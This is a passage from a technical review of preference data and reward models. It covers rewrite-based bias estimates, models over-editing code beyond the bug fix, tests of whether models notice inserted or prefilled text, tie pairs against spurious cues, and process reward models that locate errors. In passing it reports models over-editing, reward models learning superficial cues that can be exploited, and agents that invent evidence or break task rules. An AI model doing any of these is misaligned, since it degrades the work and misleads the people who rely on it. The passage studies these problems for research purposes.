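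Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. Let $R(y)$ be the score of response $y$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. For an original that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for an original that lacks it,

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

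RATE averages these differences over the dataset without using the original's score. Both texts in each comparison come from the rewriter, so any change it habitually makes, such as fixing typos, affects both scores and cancels out.

To test this, the researchers planted typos only in film reviews that began with a vowel. They then measured how much the first letter affected a reward model's scores, though it should have no effect. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and also fixed all the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the "It" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of starting with a vowel of $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0$, while comparing the two rewrites gives $-5.6-(-5.6)=0$.

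Another review began with a consonant and had no typos. Its three scores were −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the estimated effect is 0 with one rewrite and −0.1 with two. The average effect over these two reviews is −1.0 with the single-rewrite method and −0.05 with RATE. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero.

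The proof that the errors cancel requires two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. A rewriter that adds bullet points when it lengthens a text but keeps them when it shortens one would violate the first assumption. A reward model that penalizes typos in long answers but not in short ones would violate the second. Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average and may remain in any single response.

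On several leading reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. In one of their samples, a short answer about shooter games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. Lengthening seems to add 0.038 when the original is compared with the longer rewrite, but only 0.008 when the two rewrites are compared. Most of the gain probably came from cleaning up the prose. These measurements concern separate reward models, so they don't rule out length bias in DPO.

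A preference pair of an original and its rewrite has the same weakness as the single-rewrite estimate. In a pair made from the film review, the texts would differ in their opening words, six corrected spellings and two added commas, and the label wouldn't show which of these mattered.

### How far edits spread

Researchers can measure side effects more exactly in code repair, because they know the smallest fix for a bug they planted. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 Python functions and asked language models to repair them. Half of the functions needed only a one-token change. In one example, the smallest repair changes a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and handling for missing values. Both versions pass the same five tests.

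The researchers measure over-editing as

$$E=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

where $C$ is the program with the bug, $G$ the smallest repair and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d$ is the number of token edits between two programs, divided by the length of the longer one. Across 50 model configurations, the average excess among repairs that passed the tests was 0.195, so models changed nearly a fifth of the program beyond what the bug required.

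Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average to 0.131, though two-thirds of the excess remained. The request also raised the share of programs that passed by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting improved from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because it had over-edited little to begin with.

Some of this excess is legitimate, since a bug can have more than one sensible fix. But when people checked 100 repairs with a high excess, they found unnecessary edits in 82% of the cases they could classify. Among the bug types most prone to over-editing, models were best at fixing wrong slice bounds (the start and end points of a list segment). These repairs passed 87% of the time but also had the largest excess, 0.353.

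For preference data, the regularity of these extra edits is a bigger problem than their size. Models often wrapped a function in defensive checks or rerouted its data. If the repaired program is always preferred, a model could learn to add checks everywhere without learning to find the bug. Reinforcement learning can reduce the extra edits. It brought one model's excess down to 0.050 on kinds of bugs the model had not trained on, while imitation training overfitted to the kinds it had seen.

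For ordinary prose, nobody knows the smallest edit in advance, so the evidence is weaker. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to add or remove a behaviour in a response, then tests whether a reward model's score changes as an explanation predicts. In the guided procedure, a language model first checks that the behaviour distinguishes two responses and picks out the phrases that show it. The editor then uses those phrases to guide its changes. Two language models graded rewrites from 50 response pairs on a scale from 1 to 10.

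| Procedure | Adding a behaviour | Removing a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 9.4 and 9.4 | 8.0 and 8.4 |
| Guided by marked phrases | 9.6 and 9.5 | 9.3 and 9.2 |

Guidance made the most difference to removals. These high grades are weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues' distances, because one of the two judges, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites. Each grade also combines whether the edit achieved its purpose with whether it preserved the rest of the text. The gap between adding and removing under direct requests is a concern for RATE, which first assumes that side effects are equally likely when adding and when removing.

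Even the guided examples contain small changes that nobody asked for. In one, the editor had to add an invitation to specify which kind of wave the user meant, but it also deleted a stray question about whether the moon has water waves. The reward model's score rose from −4.2 to −1.7, and it is unclear how much each change contributed. In another example, the editor had to mention the source of an answer and also corrected "FM system" to "FM systems".

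### Whether models notice

A side effect of editing can become a cue only if the model in training detects it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested this with very crude edits. While a model was answering a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" it wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", and let the model continue from the altered text. Each of 19 open-weight models went through 10,100 trials, which paired each of 100 questions with each of 100 ordinary words and the phrase "Mandela effect" (a name for shared false memories).

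Three of the 19 models then judged all the answers by majority vote. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of answers contained a remark that a word was out of place. At most 1.3% of any model's answers identified the cause, that a word had been switched, and the rate across all models was below 0.1%. The remarks usually attributed the word to a typo, the user or a joke. When asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra", which corrects the answer without mentioning any interference.

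Cetoli also measured surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to a token before it appeared. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. This is equivalent to dividing a typical token's probability by 1.06 to 1.7. The size of the rise had little to do with how often a model remarked on the odd word. The model with the largest rise remarked on it in 13% of answers, while a model that remarked on it in 46% had a rise of only 0.18. So asking a model whether it has noticed an edit is a poor test of whether the edit affects its probabilities.

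The figures are weaker evidence about the edits in preference pairs, because those edits are usually fluent, while replacing every "the" with "canoe" would disturb any reader. Most of the altered answers also became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and their surprisal was compared with the average of a whole clean answer instead of the same sentence without the swap. Some of the extra surprisal may therefore come from answers that were already incoherent or fixated.

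Inserted text can be fluent and still stand out. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games where the model prefers indie ones, and asked the model whether it had written it. In the standard test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With stronger prompting, it recognised up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. The main giveaway was mismatched style.

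### Detecting a boundary and learning from it

Cetoli, and separately Wang and colleagues, tested finished models. Neither study trained a model on preference pairs, so neither shows that a model learns to use a boundary during preference training. A model would learn this only if the boundary predicts the label and using it lowers the loss.

Edit boundaries could plausibly affect what a model learns, because surprisal rises suddenly after them. If boundaries appeared mainly in rejected responses, the model could widen its margin just by making likely tokens likelier, the same shortcut that sampling temperature allows in Step-Controlled DPO. If they appeared mainly in chosen responses, the opposite change would widen the margin, and the model would learn to tolerate awkward joins. This argument doesn't apply to Step-DPO, where the model's new step follows its own opening without an unusual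 join.

None of the studies here directly tests the effect of the boundary between original and rewritten text, which would require varying the boundary while keeping the content of the edit the same. The closest evidence comes from the reward models that could judge POVID's image descriptions without seeing the images. They had learned to penalise the kind of detail that came with planted falsehoods. That detail is a trace of how the editor worked, but it is in the content of the edits rather than at the boundary.

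In a later part of their work, He and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favoring superficial features such as padding and polished wording. They left each chosen response unchanged and had GPT-4o add one of these features to the rejected response. Training on the new pairs raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of such weaknesses, from 70.2% to 77.8%, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%. These results leave open whether the model learned to discount the added features or to detect traces of GPT-4o's editing.

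GPT-4o rewrote only rejected responses, so the reward model may have learned to discount padding, to mark down GPT-4o's rewriting, or both. Scores also rose on a second bias test, from 62.6% to 70.4%, which makes it less likely that the trace of GPT-4o's rewriting explains everything. A further run in which GPT-4o rewrote the rejected responses without adding a hollow feature would have shown how much the rewriting contributed.

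A researcher could test DPO in a similar way by training a model on edited pairs, then comparing the implicit rewards it assigns to originals and to rewrites that change nothing of substance. If edited responses always won in training and the model consistently assigns higher rewards to the rewrites, it has learned something about editing itself. Comparing it with a second model, trained on pairs where edits won only half the time, would separate this from an ordinary preference for clean prose.

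### Editing both sides and letting edits lose

The most direct precaution is to send both responses through the editor, which repairs the error in one and rewrites the other with the error left in place. RATE's comparisons already have this form, though Reber and colleagues use them only for measurement. In each comparison, one text has been rewritten once and the other twice. Which text gets the second rewrite depends on whether the original had the attribute, so with equal numbers of both kinds of original, the number of rewrites doesn't favour texts with the attribute or texts without it.

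Editing both responses in a pair balances only the traces that repairs and neutral rewrites have in common. If an editor adds defensive checks when it repairs a program but not when it rephrases one, the checks still show which program was repaired.

Another precaution is to have the edited version lose half the time. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do roughly this in Crome, a method for training reward models. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then improves a weak answer on one of them or makes a strong answer worse. The improved version is preferred to its original and the worsened version is rejected, so knowing that a response was edited is little help in predicting its label. Crome then keeps only the added pairs that a baseline reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure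 about, which could upset the balance of wins and losses. The therapist replies in TD-DPO had a similar design, with GPT-4.1's edits appearing in both preferred and rejected replies.

If the edited version wins exactly half the time, a model can't predict the label just from whether a response was edited, but improvements and planted faults may still differ in other ways. Improvements may tend to add detail and planted faults may tend to make text vaguer, so a model could learn to reward detail. A developer can check for such cues by training a small classifier to predict the label from features such as length, vocabulary and the number of edits. If it does much better than chance, something besides quality probably still predicts the label.

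### Neutral pairs as ties

Crome's other ingredient is pairs in which neither response should win. For these it uses the loss

$$\ell(m)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The model therefore pays for any preference between the two texts, in either direction.

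Finding texts that tie is harder. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing an answer can also change its substance, in which case a tie label would teach the model to ignore a real difference. They tried another kind of neutral pair, in which an editor rewrites the losing answer to match the content of the winning one. They prefer a method that needs no new rewriting. They take two existing answers, including edited ones, and attach them to an unrelated question so that both are equally useless.

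Adding each kind of neutral pair gave better results than training on improved and worsened answers alone. Pairs with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, and pairs with matched content gave the best average on a version of that test with reworded and otherwise disguised inputs. A 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.8% on RewardBench with the unrelated questions, compared with 81.2% without any added pairs and 82.5% with *RRM* (2024), an earlier way of adding artificial comparisons.

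These results support neutral pairs as a remedy for surface cues in general, but they don't show that the pairs work against traces of editing, which the ablation didn't measure. Because the pairs use unrelated questions, a model could also learn to give equal scores whenever both answers are off topic and still favour edited answers when they are on topic.

### Why ties weaken a cue

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary DPO and picks the winner of each tied pair at random. On average, this gives the same loss as Crome's formula with $m$ as the margin in implicit reward.

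Suppose a model scores responses on two features, accuracy and signs of editing, and the chosen response is always both more accurate and edited. The margin between the two responses' scores is then the sum of the two features' weights, so a model that puts all its weight on accuracy has the same loss as one that puts the same weight on editing. Suppose the data also includes pairs of equally accurate responses, only one of them edited, with the winner decided by a coin toss. A weight on accuracy leaves the loss on these pairs at 0.69, because accuracy doesn't differ. A weight of 2 on editing raises it to an average of 1.13 per pair, so the model that rewards accuracy now has the lower total loss.

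Their theory covers models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features. It shows that DPO picks up a spurious feature either because the feature appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or because it correlates with a feature that matters and takes over some of that feature's weight. Both are properties of the data, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. If an editor leaves a trace in every chosen response, adding more pairs from the same editor won't weaken the cue.

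For small margins, and if the spurious features vary evenly, ties reduce the total weight on them to at most this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how strongly the paired responses differ in the spurious features in ordinary pairs and in ties, respectively. If ties make up a quarter of the data and $\sigma^2$ equals $\lambda_0$, the fraction is 0.75. If $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, the fraction is 0.375. A tie between two nearly identical texts therefore has little effect, so a neutral rewrite should carry the suspected trace as strongly as possible.

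Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age or lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Link between the irrelevant features and quality | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
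| As in training | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Suppressed | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Reversed | 64.2 | 86.7 |

The ties did not hurt performance on familiar data, and they recovered most of the performance lost when the link reversed. The test is artificial, though, because the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and could build ties that differed only in those features.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO that give a tie its own probability could use the same pairs without this decline. How the training objective represents a tie may therefore matter as well as the choice of pairs.

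### Choosing which ties to use

A tie is more useful when the model strongly prefers one of the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate that a tie pushes against a spurious feature in proportion to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the margin that the DPO-trained model gives the pair. If the model rates both responses equally, the tie teaches it nothing. The push is nearly eight times as strong at a margin of 2, where $\tanh(m/2)$ is 0.76, as at a margin of 0.2, where it is 0.10.

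This suggests a procedure that takes little compute. One trains a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs, computes its margin on every candidate tie, keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction, and retrains from scratch with those included. The researchers used a one-billion-parameter model to compare this procedure with picking ties at random.

In one of their tasks, emojis resembled a trace of editing. The safe answer to a prompt was always labeled as better, and the researchers had inserted emojis into both answers, usually more into the safe one. They made ties by pairing a safe answer with a copy of itself without emojis, then tested the model on pairs where the safe answer usually had fewer emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy was 68.4% for selected ties and 59.3% for random ones. On a version of the hotel task, it was 92.1% and 74.6%. The advantage of selecting ties shrank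 as the number selected approached the whole pool.

The emoji task shows that ties can weaken a surface cue added to a text. An emoji is easy to find and delete, but a developer who suspects that an editor has left traces often can't say what they are. Margins help because computing them doesn't require a list of cues. A developer could collect neutral rewrites from the same editor and use the largest margins to find the ones that the trained model treats most differently from their originals.

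A large margin can also mean that the rewrite wasn't neutral. If a paraphrase accidentally drops a correct step from a proof, a good model should give the two versions very different scores. Selection by margin would pick out this pair, and the tie label would train the model to ignore the missing step. Moya and colleagues assume a pool of reliable ties and leave open how to build one. In a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first of the two papers, the authors agree that ties can't correct errors in the measure used to judge the responses equal. A person could at least read through a few hundred selected ties.

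## Whether models learn to locate the first error

Keeping cues out of preference data makes a model more likely to learn about errors, but doesn't show that it has. A more direct check is to take responses in which people have marked the first error and see whether a model's scores drop there. Researchers have mostly done this with worked solutions to mathematics problems and with process reward models, which score a response step by step.

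### Labels from people and labels from sampling

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one of the best-known process reward models on people's judgments of the steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They released about 800,000 of these step labels as a dataset called PRM800K. Such labels take a lot of expert time, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human readers with a language model. The model continues a solution several times from the end of a step, and the step's label depends on whether the continuations reach the known answer.

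Human judgement and sampling measure different things. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make the human judgement precise by labelling openings instead of single steps. An opening of $t$ steps gets the label $y_t=0$ if it contains no error and $y_t=1$ otherwise. The label can change from 0 to 1 as the solution continues, but never back, and the step where it changes is the first error. Single steps are harder to label because a step after an error may follow correctly from a false result. The scheme doesn't fit solutions that go back and repair a mistake, so Jia and colleagues sketch a version for these that judges only the reasoning the solution still relies on.

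A success rate can conflict with this label in both directions. Suppose a problem asks how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. One solution starts by converting the departure time to 34,800 seconds after midnight. This is correct, but the numbers that follow are large, and the model gets the right answer (205) in only 40% of its continuations. Another solution starts by saying that the train arrives in the evening. This is false, but the answer doesn't depend on it, and 90% of continuations succeed, so ranking by success rate would put the false opening above the correct one.

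A yes-or-no label can be even more lenient if a single successful continuation is enough for a step to pass. Sampling more continuations then makes the label worse at catching errors. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step passes 57% of the time with eight continuations and more than 80% of the time with sixteen.

### Learning location from outcome labels

An outcome label covers a whole solution, so it is not obvious how a model could learn from it where the error is. Jia and colleagues treat this as multiple-instance learning, a method for data in which only groups have labels. For example, a pathologist may know that a tissue slide contains a tumour without having marked where. Here the group consists of all openings of one solution, including the complete solution, and it counts as faulty if at least one opening contains an error.

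The model estimates the probability $p_t$ that the first $t$ steps contain an error. Training it on an outcome label requires combining these estimates into a single prediction. Jia and colleagues used the largest estimate, which is the obvious choice, and found that the trained model's estimates for faulty solutions stayed near zero until the last step, where they rose sharply. The model can predict the outcome from the complete solution alone, so the loss did not reward flagging the error earlier.

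They therefore use a weighted average:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

A small $\alpha$ gives nearly all the weight to the largest estimate, and a large $\alpha$ gives a plain average. For the estimates 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.84 with $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.62 with $\alpha=1$. With $\alpha=1$, flagging only the last step no longer works well, because the estimates 0, 0, 0 and 1 combine to 0.48 and a faulty solution still produces a substantial loss.

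The average also raises the estimates for error-free openings of faulty solutions. Correct solutions that begin similarly lower them again. As with "Sydney", the model has to learn the error's location from repetition, because only error-free openings should also appear in correct solutions.

The proof behind the method by Jia and colleagues assumes that, for any set of error-free openings, the ratio of wrong to right solutions containing them stays below some fixed bound. If this holds and $\alpha$ is small enough, the true labels are the only estimates that minimise the expected loss. The assumption fails for a problem so hard that the sampled solutions are never right. Error-free openings then appear only in wrong solutions, so the outcome labels for that problem can't distinguish them from the error. The model would have to apply what it learned from easier problems. The theorem also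 doesn't guarantee that training finds the minimum.

A second assumption is that a solution is labeled wrong exactly when it contains an error. Labels based on final answers violate this assumption whenever a faulty solution reaches the correct answer, as in the wallet problem that Setlur and colleagues described.

### Final answers against step labels

Jia and colleagues evaluated their models on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error or the absence of one. The model has to name the exact step, or report that there is no error. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions for which it names the right step, and $c$ the share of error-free solutions for which it raises no alarm. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

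$$F_1=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

A model that never reports an error has $c=100\%$ but $a=0$, so it scores zero. The table gives the average F1 over the benchmark's four groups of problems, for two base models trained on similar sets of solutions.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels from sampling (Math-Shepherd) | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| The same labels with a ranking loss (PQM) | 30.2 | 38.1 |
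| Final answers, implicit reward | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| Final answers, weighted average | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Training on final answers with the weighted average worked better than training on step labels from sampling. The larger model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels correctly judged more than 90% of error-free solutions in every group to be error-free, but it found the first error in only 4% of the faulty solutions to the hardest problems. This pattern would be expected if many wrong steps were labeled correct in its training data. The weighted average raised the figure to 11%, which is still very low.

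These models used $\alpha=1$, so no opening could get more than 2.7 times the weight of another in the same solution. This made the method closer to plain averaging than to the small-$\alpha$ case in the theorem. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha=1$ using one of the four groups of test problems.

Outcome labels look much better in a comparison with human step labels. With 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, the weighted average reached an F1 of 64.3, close to that of a model trained on every step label. On reasoning problems from 14 fields, including law and chemistry, it scored 46.0 and the step-labelled model 49.5. But the researchers derived the outcome labels from existing step labels, not from final answers, marking a solution as wrong if any of its steps was wrong. Certifying that a long solution contains no error takes most of the work of labelling its steps,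 so the results don't show that labels based on final answers are nearly as good as step labels. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still lags behind models trained on human step labels.

To test how much harm lucky answers might do, they replaced 20% of the correct solutions in the PRM800K data with faulty ones and kept the label "correct". The F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, so this kind of noise probably doesn't explain the low scores of the models trained on final answers, though those models also had different base models and training solutions.

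### How often models find the first error

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor final answers. To score a guess that step $j$ is the first error, they put a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. They then add up the log-probabilities that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to these signs:

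$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after the three steps of a solution. The probability that the first error is in step three is then $0.9\times0.8\times0.7$, or about 0.50. The probability that there is no error is about 0.22, and the probabilities that the first error is in step one or in step two are each lower than that.

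Rather than pick the best guess for each solution separately, Gadetsky and colleagues score guesses for about 13 solutions in one long text, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a process reward model to make guesses that score highly together. Identical guesses can also score highly together, for instance if they all place the first error in step one, so the researchers added a penalty for batches dominated by "step one" or "no error".

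The table shows the results on ProcessBench in percent, from the easiest problems to the hardest.

| Problems | First error found | Error-free solutions cleared | F1 | F1, best separate guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 | 89 | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| MATH | 41 | 72 | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 35 | 55 | 42.7 | 29.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 34 | 48 | 39.8 | 26.6 |

Training on the joint score clearly helped, especially on harder problems. But the model still missed the first error in more than half of the faulty solutions to GSM8K's word problems. These figures come from a 14-billion-parameter model in May 2026, so today's strongest models probably do better. Jia and colleagues used different base models, so the figures don't show which of the two methods is better.

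The model was poor at locating the first error, but it chose between answers about as well as process reward models trained with labels. When it picked the best of eight answers to each problem, 60.1% of its picks were right on average across three tests, while the process reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Choosing well among complete answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can find the error in a bad one.

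*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the question from mathematics to agents that use tools. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at tasks such as web research and customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes making up evidence and breaking the rules of the task. In one example of a −1 step, an agent accepts a user's claim instead of checking it with a tool. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

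The strongest of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. But it agreed with people on where the first error was, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. A model can label most steps correctly and still miss the first error. If people mark steps four to ten of a ten-step attempt as wrong and a model marks only steps five to ten, nine of its ten labels are right. Fan and colleagues give a similar explanation: one early mistake makes many later steps wrong and hides the root cause.

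First-error accuracy can also be higher than step accuracy. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, Llama-3.2-3B labelled 44.3% of steps correctly but matched human labels of the first error in 58.4% of attempts. Confusing neutral steps with correct ones lowers step accuracy without affecting first-error accuracy. A model also gets credit for each error-free attempt in which it flags nothing, so one that rarely reports errors can still score fairly well. ProcessBench's F1 score avoids this problem, and the two benchmarks' figures are not comparable.

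The step labels are also uncertain. Two annotators who had seen suggestions from three language models agreed on 89.1% of steps. When other annotators relabelled 100 attempts without suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. On this evidence, the best model's step accuracy was fairly close to human agreement.

### Errors near the end of a response

An error's position can affect whether a reward model detects it. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false or harmful statements into the rejected copy of each response, and similar but true or harmless ones at the same places in the chosen copy. Since both copies contain insertions, a model can't identify the worse one just by detecting inserted text.

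A Skywork reward model, which outputs a score, was more accurate when the errors came towards the end of a response. GPT-4o, which compares responses in words, did worse with errors in the middle than with errors at either end, and its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. The reward model handled longer responses better. But the responses contained one error per thousand tokens, so longer ones had more errors, and this result doesn't show that the reward model could find a single error in a very long text.

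Huang and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to rely on the second half of its input because training pairs differ there. The first part is the prompt, which both responses share.

This could explain why a reward model gives little weight to the prompt. It is a less convincing explanation for why a model would give little weight to the beginning of a response, because two independent responses usually differ from the first sentence on. It also fits poorly with Qi and colleagues' finding that the first 40% of each response in a Skywork dataset trained a reward model about as well as the full text. Training on such data should teach a model to use early text.

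At least two other explanations are possible. A reward model usually computes its score from the last token, where nearby text may have more influence than distant text. The stray turn markers in the Skywork data may also have taught the model to rely on cues late in a response.

Hybrid responses would allow a proper test of why reward models do better on late errors. Researchers could train one reward model on pairs that differ only in an early passage and another on pairs that differ only in a late passage, keeping lengths equal. If Huang and colleagues are right, the model trained on early differences should lose its advantage on late errors. If the advantage comes from reading the reward at the last token, both models should keep it. DPO's implicit reward might not have this bias, because it is a sum over all tokens.

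### Too much credit for plausible steps

Process reward models also tend to accept wrong steps that sound right. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured this on PRMBench, a test of many kinds of step error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open model, accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o accepted 42% of the incorrect steps. The bias isn't universal. GenPRM-7B accepted only 26% of the incorrect steps, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones.

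Agrawal and colleagues blame an imbalance in the labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps but only 14.2% of solutions are correct, because a faulty solution often contains several correct steps before its first error. A model that tends to label steps correct is usually right on such data.

Their training method, PRISM, uses comparisons instead of separate verdicts. Each comparison has one opening with a right and a wrong next step, and the model learns to score the right one higher. PRISM resembles Step-DPO but produces a reward model. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 comparisons, and the researchers raised the total to roughly 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. A later step may be true but comes too early, such as writing down the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation.

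After training, the Qwen model accepted 47.1% of incorrect steps, down from 69.3%, but it also rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Part of this change could come from a stricter cut-off, but the researchers report a better trade-off across a range of cut-offs. When they used the ordinary loss on the enlarged data, the model still accepted 67.0% of incorrect steps. That data came from matched comparisons, so it presumably contained about as many wrong steps as right ones. If so, balancing the labels does little by itself, at least for a model that has already learned the bias, and the comparison loss matters more.

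A model trained on premature steps could learn to notice when a step mentions a quantity that earlier steps haven't derived, which is useful but won't help it find a wrong sum. Agrawal and colleagues chose premature steps partly because artificially altered steps can contain superficial artefacts that a model may exploit. Edited preference pairs raise the same concern.

Accepting fewer wrong steps may not always make a model better at finding the first error. To identify step $k$ as the first error, a model has to accept the $k-1$ sound steps before it and then reject step $k$. If verdicts on different steps were independent, the Qwen model's rates on PRMBench would give it a 25% chance of finding a first error at step five and 20% at step ten. For the version trained with PRISM, the chances would be 31% and 16%. That version would do better on early errors but worse on late ones, because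 every additional sound step is another chance for a false alarm. Real verdicts aren't independent, and a looser cut-off would help with long solutions. Agrawal and colleagues report that results on ProcessBench, which requires models to find the first error, followed the same trend as on PRMBench.

False acceptances do more lasting damage than false alarms when a model picks from many sampled answers. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is right, and a judge accepts every right answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. However many answers one samples, the chance that an accepted answer is right stays at

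$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

Suppose a fraction $p=0.4$ of sampled answers are right, and a judge accepts all of those plus a fraction $\alpha=0.3$ of the wrong ones. Then 69% of the accepted answers are right. With $\alpha=0.15$, 82% are. If the judge instead rejects some right answers but accepts no wrong ones, the only effect is that more samples are needed. A judge that accepts wrong answers would also leave errors in the shared openings of Step-DPO's pairs.

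### Whether DPO's token rewards mark the error

DPO assigns a reward to every token, so a model trained with it could in principle locate errors without any step labels. Most evidence that this happens comes from selected examples, such as the Reddit summary with a false salary and the heat maps of Step-Controlled DPO. The comparison by Jia and colleagues includes a larger test of a similar method. Their implicit-reward model scores steps the way DPO does, but they trained it to predict whether individual solutions were correct rather than on preference pairs.

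Its average F1 for the Qwen model was 32.5. Averaged over the four groups of problems, it located the first error in 36% of faulty solutions, compared with 28% for the weighted-average method. But it correctly marked only 30% of error-free solutions as having no errors, compared with 88% for the weighted-average method. The implicit reward evidently dropped at many correct steps as well as at many errors. With the Llama model, it located the first error in 21% of faulty solutions and correctly marked 65% of error-free ones, so the base model and the choice of cut-off make a big difference.

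Jia and colleagues attribute the weakness to the sum over steps, which gives each step the same training signal whether or not it caused the outcome. Implicit rewards trained on pairs with a shared opening might locate errors better, because the signal starts only where the responses diverge. ProcessBench would be a good test of this.

Zhao and colleagues found limited overlap between the tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, early and late in a DPO run. The top 20% of tokens at the two points overlapped by 56%, compared with 20% for two random sets. In a separate run with their own method, Se-DPO, the token weights changed more, with an overlap of 33.6%. They argue that rankings settle as training goes on.

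Rankings would settle whatever the model had learned. The researchers compare each stage with the final model, so agreement has to reach 100% at the end. Their training runs also used a shrinking learning rate, which increasingly limits how much the rewards can change.

A stable score can also be wrong. If a solution has a slip in line four and a false answer in line eight, a model might give line eight the lowest reward throughout training. Its score would be stable, but the model would never locate the slip. Another model's lowest reward might move from line two to line six and finally to line four, making its score unstable but correct in the end. Only a comparison with marked errors can distinguish these cases.

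The distinction matters for Se-DPO because of how it sets its weights. Zhao and colleagues show that, if the noise in different tokens is independent, the weight that best reduces noise in the margin is

$$c_t\propto\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

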